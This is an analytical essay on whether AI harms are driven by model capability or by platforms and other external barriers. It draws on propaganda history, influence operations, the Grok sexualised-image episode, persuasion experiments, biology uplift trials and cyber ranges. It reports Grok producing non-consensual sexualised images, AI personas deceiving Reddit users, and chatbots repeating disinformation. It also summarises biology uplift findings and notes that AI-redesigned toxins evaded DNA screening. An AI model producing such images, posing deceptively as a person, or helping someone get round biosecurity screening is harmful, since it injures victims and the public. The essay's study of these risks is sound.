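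Danning also tested whether radio reception helped predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this with many random splits. Given two villages, the model identified the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it. He takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the radio measure.

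This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions of the model include each village's commune. Communes account for 72% of the variation in reception, so the second version still contains most of the information about radio. A factor that caused a tenth of the violence might also improve predictions too little to notice. Still, in this model, a map of RTLM's signal would have been almost no help in identifying in advance the villages in greatest danger.

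Other research also suggests that radio played a limited role. Nyseth Brehm (2017) compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing, although this approach misses the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on. Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019) rejects the common belief that radio was the main driver of the genocide, but accepts that it had "some marginal and conditional effects", especially around the capital.

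Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect and that an estimate of 10% is modest enough to fit with most of this work. FIRE, the American free-speech organisation he worked for, announced his article under a bolder headline, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*. RTLM most likely caused some of the violence, but not most of it. If the 10% estimate is right, 51,000 people took part in the genocide because of one radio station, which is an enormous harm even though it is a small share of the total.

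### What else changed besides the medium

The Rwandan and German studies compare places at the same time, so they are much better evidence about cause than a comparison between 1996 and 2016. The number of people online grew enormously over those twenty years, and Karpf points out that the internet of the 1990s was bad at propaganda partly because it had no mass audience. Suppose, for illustration, that a rumour reached 10,000 people in 1996 and a similar one reached 10 million in 2016, a thousandfold increase. If 20 times as many people were online, reach per internet user grew only fiftyfold. If partisan anger had also made each user five times as likely to pass rumours on, feeds and advertising would explain at most a tenfold increase.

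The techniques also changed. Nobody in 1996 had swarms of partly automated accounts, or advertising software that could choose an audience by its browsing history. These tools count towards capability, so some of what looks like the effect of a new medium is the effect of more capable propagandists.

Comparing neighbouring villages avoids most of these problems, but it can detect only effects that differ between villages. If RTLM emboldened officials everywhere, or if politicians everywhere learned from online lies that voters were not paying attention, places with and without exposure would change together and the comparison would miss the effect. Karpf worries most about an effect of this kind. *From Panic to Policy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the related point that researchers have no control group for a whole society's media, because nobody lives outside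 it.

Historians also tend to study propaganda that preceded a disaster or a shock, which makes wide reach look more dangerous than it usually is. Failed campaigns are much less well known. The American armed forces have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results. Even Russia's notorious campaign before the 2016 election may have done little. *From Panic to Policy* describes a study by Eady and colleagues that found no significant link between exposure to Russian content and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes.

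*From Panic to Policy* also argues that if researchers cannot work out how media influence people, hostile governments probably cannot either. This is a reasonable warning against panic, but it does not show that those governments are harmless. A government can have an effect that nobody can measure, and it can try many messages and repeat whatever seems to work.

The biggest limitation of this test is that it holds technique constant, as in the example of the forger on the website and the network, so differences in capability cannot explain any of the difference in harm. Media history before AI offers few cases in which the medium stayed the same while people's skill at persuasion or forgery changed greatly, because people wrote almost all the propaganda and their abilities changed slowly. The history therefore shows that surroundings can greatly affect harm, but it cannot establish the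 middle claim.

### From older media to AI

The historical cases are most relevant to AI when people use it to make things that others spread, such as fake news stories or forged pictures. A change to a ranking system or an advertising rule can still determine within months whether a business built on such content succeeds or fails, and no test of the model would detect that change. Experiments on current feeds can test particular changes more directly than historical cases can.

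The record of propaganda is much less relevant to harms that need no audience, such as those caused by a pathogen or a computer worm. Propaganda works only if people believe it or act on it, which is one reason it so often fails despite wide reach. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's computers does not have to persuade the patients of anything, so the failures of propaganda are no reason to expect cyberattacks to fail as well.

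AI systems can also be media. A chatbot that millions of people consult about politics is closer to a radio station than to a forger, and its owner decides what it tells them. German radio did not need better transmitters to become dangerous, and similarly, a new owner, or a government with power over the existing one, could change a chatbot's political slant without making it more capable. An assessor would have to ask who controls the system and what stops them from misusing it, which neither a capability score nor the number of users would reveal.

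Finally, AI could weaken defences that depended on the cost of human work. Suppose a fake news site in Veles takes one person's full-time effort and earns $1,000 a month. Google then bars it from its advertising programme, and other advertisers pay only $30 a month. Anyone who could earn the average monthly salary of $371 would give up the site. But if an AI system could run it for $5 a month, it would still make a profit of $25, and one person with 100 such sites would make $2,500, as long as the sites did not compete for the same readers. The same advertising ban would no longer be enough to close the business down.

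## AI-generated content and the platforms that carry it

In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but gives propagandists no new abilities. A fake news site that costs $5 a month to run still needs readers, and they argued that finding readers had always been the hard part. They therefore expected little from watermarks and AI detectors, and preferred to strengthen existing defences such as fact-checking.

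### Why more disinformation may not mean more readers

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) sets out the argument in more detail. False stories are already plentiful, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions reads most of them and can already find as many as it wants. More false stories would matter only if some demand for them were unmet.

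They gave a similar answer to the worry that AI would make false stories more convincing. Most people get their news from a handful of popular outlets and would never see the improved versions. Reliable news is also so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation overtook it. However, a false story could do damage long before then.

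The argument about quantity depends on whether new posts compete for the same readers. Suppose a propagandist has 5,000 followers who each read ten posts a month. If AI lets the propagandist write 20,000 posts instead of 1,000, the followers still read ten each, or 50,000 in total. But if the propagandist publishes the posts as comments under other people's articles, and five strangers see each one, total views rise from 5,000 to 100,000.

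Simon and colleagues drew mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. In a footnote, they also set aside the possibility that chatbots might pose as people, befriend users and then feed them falsehoods. They called this entirely speculative at the time.

### How far recent campaigns have spread

Investigators often judge the spread of an influence campaign with a six-category scale that Nimmo designed for the Brookings Institution in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). A campaign can move up or down the scale as its messages travel.

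| Category | How far the campaign gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream media reported it |
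| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | Emails that Russian military intelligence stole from the US Democratic Party, once WikiLeaks offered to publish them |
| Six | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | The same emails, once they led the party's chair to resign |

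The scale measures potential impact because outsiders rarely know what a campaign is trying to achieve and cannot poll its audience before and after. Nimmo's example is two opposing rallies that Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised in Houston in 2016. Fewer than a dozen people attended one rally and about 60 the other, and nobody was hurt, but the story alarmed analysts, including Nimmo, when it came out.

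A rating's accuracy also depends on the investigators' information. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The next year, OpenAI acknowledged that later research indicated the partnerships were probably fictional.

By 2024 Nimmo was an investigator at OpenAI, and he told LAist that AI did not help propagandists with their main challenge, distribution. OpenAI's reports from 2026 mostly fit that view. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that campaigned against American data centres. Most of the network's posts on X got little or no response, and OpenAI rated it Category One, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. Many Americans already disliked data centres, so polls showing opposition are not evidence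 that the campaign worked.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate effort. Its operators promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed famous scholars and ranked countries by "sovereignty". They used ChatGPT to write social media posts that linked to the site, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked there were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

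OpenAI's October 2026 report allows a closer comparison, because it covers operators who tried several routes to an audience. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists and offered their articles to small and medium-sized publications. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. They had the same model for both, but the articles borrowed audiences that the outlets had already built. (Followers are not readers, so the articles' true audience is unknown.)

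The Russian campaign in the same report spread further with less help from AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from the country. That would fit Category Five. OpenAI considers the campaign the widest-reaching operation it has found, yet the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

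These cases support the bottleneck claim, with some reservations. In their reports, the Russians also took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI can see only campaigns that used its own products, and it has a commercial interest in finding that those products made little difference.

Evidence from elections supports the same conclusion. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a 2024 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, found that half of the cases it examined from that year's elections around the world involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a forged news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. Given that margin, the forgery did not decide the result, though it may have had a small effect.

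### Sexualised images on X

Kapoor and Narayanan did not apply their argument to all AI-generated content. They complained that attention to disinformation was crowding out a more urgent problem, fake sexual images of real people. Such an image can harm its victim even if only a few classmates or colleagues see it, so the harm depends less on wide distribution. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X produced these images in enormous numbers with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI-generated content and platforms, although several conditions changed within a few weeks.

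The underlying ability already existed. Besides the Telegram bot with its 100,000 images, dedicated websites and apps turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that such tools "make millions and reach millions" and that people had misused chatbots from Google and OpenAI in this way. A forum called Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

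Grok had done something similar in May 2025, when people replied to women's photographs on X with "remove her clothes" and Grok answered publicly with pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Newcombe's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* reported that dozens of users appeared to be doing this. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that Grok began to refuse these requests after the news outlet 404 Media covered the practice.

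Grok differed from earlier tools in how few steps the abuse took. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process as finding a tool, uploading a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it elsewhere. On X, the photograph was usually already there, and one reply made the image and published it in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. In December 2025, xAI also gave Grok a new image-editing feature, so capability and convenience improved together.

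On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold increase. It conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million of the latter were sexualised images of women.

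The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that covered men and children and included anyone shown in underwear or swimwear. It classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in eleven days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Neither estimate is limited to non-consensual images, since some adult performers asked Grok to edit their own pictures.

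Most of the surge seems to have come from a rise in attempts. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Grok was therefore already making such pictures in response to simple requests around the time Musk posted his. A test of the model on 30 December would probably have given much the same result as one on 2 January, but it would not have predicted the millions of extra images.

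X first responded on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) by restricting image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction and made almost all of them afterwards. In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%.

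If subscribers kept making as many images as before, the paywall alone would have cut output by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell from a half to a tenth, so the number of such images would have dropped to about 4% of its earlier level (0.22 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5). Indicator expected the fashion to fade, so some of the drop might have happened anyway.

The restrictions were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists could still obtain sexualised images of people who had not consented. Grok's separate app and website also remained open, and AI Forensics reports that they produced far more explicit material than the account on X ever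 had. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* shows that the problem continued after the scandal.

Fontana and colleagues provide the best measurement of what remained on X. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, of which about 50,000 included a Grok-generated image that they could analyse. An AI model flagged suspicious cases and a person checked each one. They confirmed 1,526 conversations, about 3% of the 50,000, in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. This share cannot be compared with the earlier 53%, which included anyone in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for. Repeat users, 170 in total, accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%, so suspending a few accounts could have prevented many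 of them.

How easily victims could get an image removed also depended on the platform. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported intimate images to X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringement. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright but removed none of the others within three weeks. Outsiders can seldom check such practices. X refused Fontana's team official access to its data, and Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

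The Grok case supports the infrastructure view more strongly than the disinformation campaigns do. Publicity, free access and automatic publication turned an existing kind of abuse into a mass activity, and X reduced it within days without withdrawing the model. But the case doesn't separate the platform's effect from the model's. The abuse depended on Grok's ability to edit a photograph convincingly from one short sentence, and a weaker tool on the same platform would have produced far less harm. xAI also chose looser safeguards than its rivals, so Grok differed from ChatGPT in more than its connection to X. The Spokesman-Review reported that OpenAI and Google had relatively strict rules about what their chatbots would generate.

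### Experiments with feeds and forwarding

Experiments can isolate the effect of distribution better than a scandal can. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. In one experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. These people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about current events. Their political attitudes did not change significantly, and they did not become less polarised.

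In the other experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Again, the researchers found no significant change in attitudes or polarisation. Exposure and belief therefore need to be measured separately, since the people a platform no longer reaches may be those who would have ignored the message anyway.

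There are reasons to be cautious about these null results. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta's emergency changes to its ranking around the election had reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The ordinary feed in the comparison was therefore less harmful than usual. The experiments, like the comparison of Rwandan villages, would also miss any effect on society as a whole.

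Later experiments on X did find effects on opinion. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US campaign. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect was small, but the experiment lasted only ten days and changed only the order of posts.

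*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, suggests why switching off an algorithm might achieve little. In a 2023 experiment, people who switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not have the opposite effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after the ranking was turned off. If removing a feature changes nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature never had an effect.

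Messaging apps have no ranked feed, so WhatsApp tried to slow rumours by limiting forwarding. In 2019, it let users forward a message to at most five chats at once, down from twenty. In April 2020, it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times. It later reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70%.

Whether such a limit stops a rumour depends on how contagious the rumour is. If each recipient passes it on to an average of 1.5 others, it reaches about 58 new people in the tenth round and is still growing. If the limit halves that average to 0.75, the rumour dies out after reaching about four people in all. But if the limit cuts the average from six to three, the number of new recipients still triples each round, and the rumour takes about 16 rounds instead of ten to reach 60 million people in a round.

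In 2019, Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated forwarding limits with data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They also found that the limits could delay a message considerably but did not stop highly viral ones. A delay may still be useful if fact-checkers or election officials can respond in time.

Tiago Ventura and colleagues then tested the effect on beliefs by paying some WhatsApp users, before Brazil's 2022 election, to stop the app from automatically downloading photographs and videos. These users remembered seeing fewer of the false rumours then circulating, but they were no better at judging which rumours were true and were just as polarised.

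### How better AI could get round the bottleneck

Every experiment on feeds and forwarding took the content as given. A stronger objection to the bottleneck claim is that a sufficiently capable model could reach an audience on its own, a possibility Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* raised soon after Kapoor and Narayanan made their argument. Platforms filter much of what people post by examining the text, and developers could train a model to write text that passes these filters. The effect would be greatest on smaller platforms, since large companies also check addresses, behaviour and account histories.

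The Iranian articles are a related case of good writing helping content get distributed. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. If he is right, the model's writing ability increased the campaign's reach. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. But another article appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review, so its publication there did not depend on writing quality.

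AI-generated articles can also reach a publication without going through its editors. Latin American news sites published Spanish articles that Chinese operators had written with AI, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025). The operators may have paid some of the sites to publish the articles, in which case AI supplied the text but not the distribution.

AI personas bypass the bottleneck more directly, since they need neither an editor nor a viral post. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its Claude model to run more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X for political clients. The operator used Claude to write their comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. None of the content went viral, but the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. This was close to the possibility that Simon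 and colleagues had dismissed as speculative less than two years earlier.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that Nimmo's Breakout Scale misses campaigns that reach people through direct conversation, because it measures how far messages spread. Suppose 100 personas on two platforms each talk to 50 strangers a day. They reach 5,000 people daily, or up to 150,000 in a month, even if nobody repeats their messages. This would be a Category Two operation at most. If one employee could run five such accounts by hand, the same campaign would need 20 employees. AI increases reach directly here, because the operator no longer depends on others to pass the message on.

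*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science* by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, describes groups of AI personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with one another and adjust their messages to people's reactions. If dozens of these personas pose as independent neighbours and express the same opinion, a reader may conclude that most people hold it. The article warns about what such groups could do, but it has little evidence that they have yet changed an election or a policy. Even if the personas write well, platforms can still detect them by their connections and timing.

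Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum Change My View, where people post an opinion and reward anyone who changes their mind. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and received more than 100 of these rewards. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers abandoned plans to publish after an outcry. The experiment suggests that AI personas can persuade people who do not know they are talking to a machine. But users of this forum ask to hear opposing views, which makes them unusually easy to reach and perhaps to persuade.

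### What a conversation can change

Controlled experiments give better estimates of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a single message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, more than a third of the immediate effect remained. Persuasive skill therefore includes the ability to answer the reader's objections, which a written article lacks.

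Hackenburg and colleagues made AI models up to 51% more persuasive with additional training and up to 27% more persuasive with different instructions, while using personal information about the listener added little. This partly supports Simon and colleagues, who had doubted that personalisation would be powerful. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer that rewarded its chatbot for changing people's minds might unintentionally cause it to make more false claims.

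Chatbots can also change voters' support for candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, also from 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues asked Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier US elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by around ten points.

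In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot, so its influence would still depend on distribution. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues included this step in a 2025 study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They found in experiments that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. After adding the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 using conventional methods.

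That is a saving of between a quarter and a half, but Chen and colleagues found conventional campaigning much easier to expand. A party can buy another million television viewers more easily than it can get another million people to debate a chatbot. Their estimate supports the bottleneck claim for a campaign that has to recruit its audience, and gives the model's persuasive skill only a modest role.

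### Chatbots that already have an audience

A chatbot that people already use has little need to recruit an audience. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's users asked it about an election in a given week, it would have 12 million political conversations without anyone buying an advertisement or inventing a persona. For a chatbot of this size, harm depends much more on what the model says and how persuasive it is than on distribution.

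A small change to a chatbot can alter what it tells every user. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The change was so clumsy that users noticed it at once. A slight bias in answers about one election candidate would be much harder to spot, particularly in private conversations.

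Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot by publishing material for it to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with different questions. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly in response to narrow questions that reliable sources had covered little.

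The two results probably differ largely because NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was known to promote. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation also suggests that reliable publishers could help, without any change to the model, by covering the neglected subjects. But a developer can make its search tool better at recognising untrustworthy sites, which would reach every user at once.

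## Barriers outside the model in cyberattack and biological risk

A pathogen or a computer break-in can do harm without an audience, so the barriers differ from those that limit propaganda. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. A hacker has to get past security controls and the people watching for intruders. If the infrastructure view is right, these barriers should limit harm even while models improve quickly. The largest laboratory trial in biology suggests they did in 2025, but nobody has repeated it with the models of 2026. In cybersecurity, models have overcome some of the barriers within months.

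### Writing a plan and doing the laboratory work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The report covers models released up to October 2025 and is meant to show general trends rather than compare particular models.

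Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 34% with a model. If half the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 82%.

A good protocol is only useful to someone who can carry it out. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers in a laboratory. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*,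 2026).

The trial team randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The developers' safety filters were off, so filtering could not explain a poor result. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, explains that the virus they used cannot replicate by itself and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

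Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for AISI's protocols, about 19 people in the AI group would have finished. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect of that size on completing the work, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

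Some of the other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

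The difference between planning and practice most likely comes from the type of work, not the models' age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used models of the same generation as the laboratory trial's, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that needed only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they also beat the experts on three of the four sets of problems with expert scores. About 90% said the models' safeguards had caused them little difficulty in getting sensitive information. Participants knew which group they were in and a few found test questions online, but these limits are unlikely to explain results so different from the laboratory trial's.

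Better plans might not lead to more finished work if the people with the practical skill to carry them out could already plan without AI. Suppose that, out of 100 novices, ten can write a feasible plan without AI and 34 can with it, but only six have the practical skill to carry one out. If all six could already plan without AI, six people succeed either way. If practical skill is unrelated to planning ability, AI raises the expected number of successes from 0.6 to about two. Hong's results look more like the first case, in which practical skill is the bottleneck, but too few people finished to rule out the second.

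Participants' experiences also suggest that practical skill was a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People in the AI group who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who interacted with it more did better. AISI has described these studies only briefly and hopes to publish more of the results.

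The trial's result could be too high or too low because its conditions differed from those of a real attempt. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. A determined group could work longer and divide the tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. They also have a shorter "distance to harm", in CSIS's terms, than the people in the trial.

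### What is known about newer models

Laboratory evidence has not kept up with the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares human trials since 2023. The other laboratory trials it lists include one with eight participants and one with ten.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a more recent trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus but did no laboratory work. They used either Reflection's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection scored the plans on 14 points that a protocol would need to succeed in practice. Plans written with Beam scored lower, but the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the comparison group also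 had a capable model, the result concerns only the marginal risk that Beam adds beyond Kimi K3, and the two models could both have helped novices enormously. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

Without newer trials, assessors have to rely on judgement, and experts misjudged the results of the first. Before the results came out, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. They overestimated both the novices' skill and the help they would get from AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they also considered an outbreak caused by people twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They evidently expected other barriers to offset much of the improvement,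 but doubling even a small chance of a pandemic would justify expensive precautions.

Practical skill may also become less of a barrier. AISI found in mid-2025 that models had begun to outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, but 40% of participants in the AI group of Hong's trial never uploaded an image. People more used to working with AI might get more help from the same models.

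### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The trial's participants received the DNA they needed, but most people who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would have to buy the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a match, a specialist reviews the order, and the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The company can then refuse to send it.

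Screening by DNA suppliers largely avoids the missing-context problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described for phishing. A supplier has the customer's name, employer and delivery address, so it can refuse a suspicious order without turning away every biologist. Using a model that writes better protocols doesn't make the supplier more likely to approve the order.

Screening works much better if every supplier does it, but in many countries it has long been voluntary. Suppose 90% of suppliers screen and their checks stop 95% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95), but one who looked for a supplier that did not screen would always succeed. Persuading another 5% of suppliers to screen would not stop that buyer, but legally requiring all of them to do so might.

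AI can also make screening less effective. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI protein-design tools could alter known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise the corresponding DNA. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the toxins. The software's makers then updated it, and the new versions caught about 97% of the altered designs that seemed most likely to work. The barrier held in this case because researchers found the weakness first and the suppliers' software was easy to update. An estimate of how well screening works could therefore go out of date when a new design tool appears, even if the suppliers change nothing.

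### A hardened network with no defenders

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, and an AI agent can carry out most of one itself. AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Eight months later, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range.

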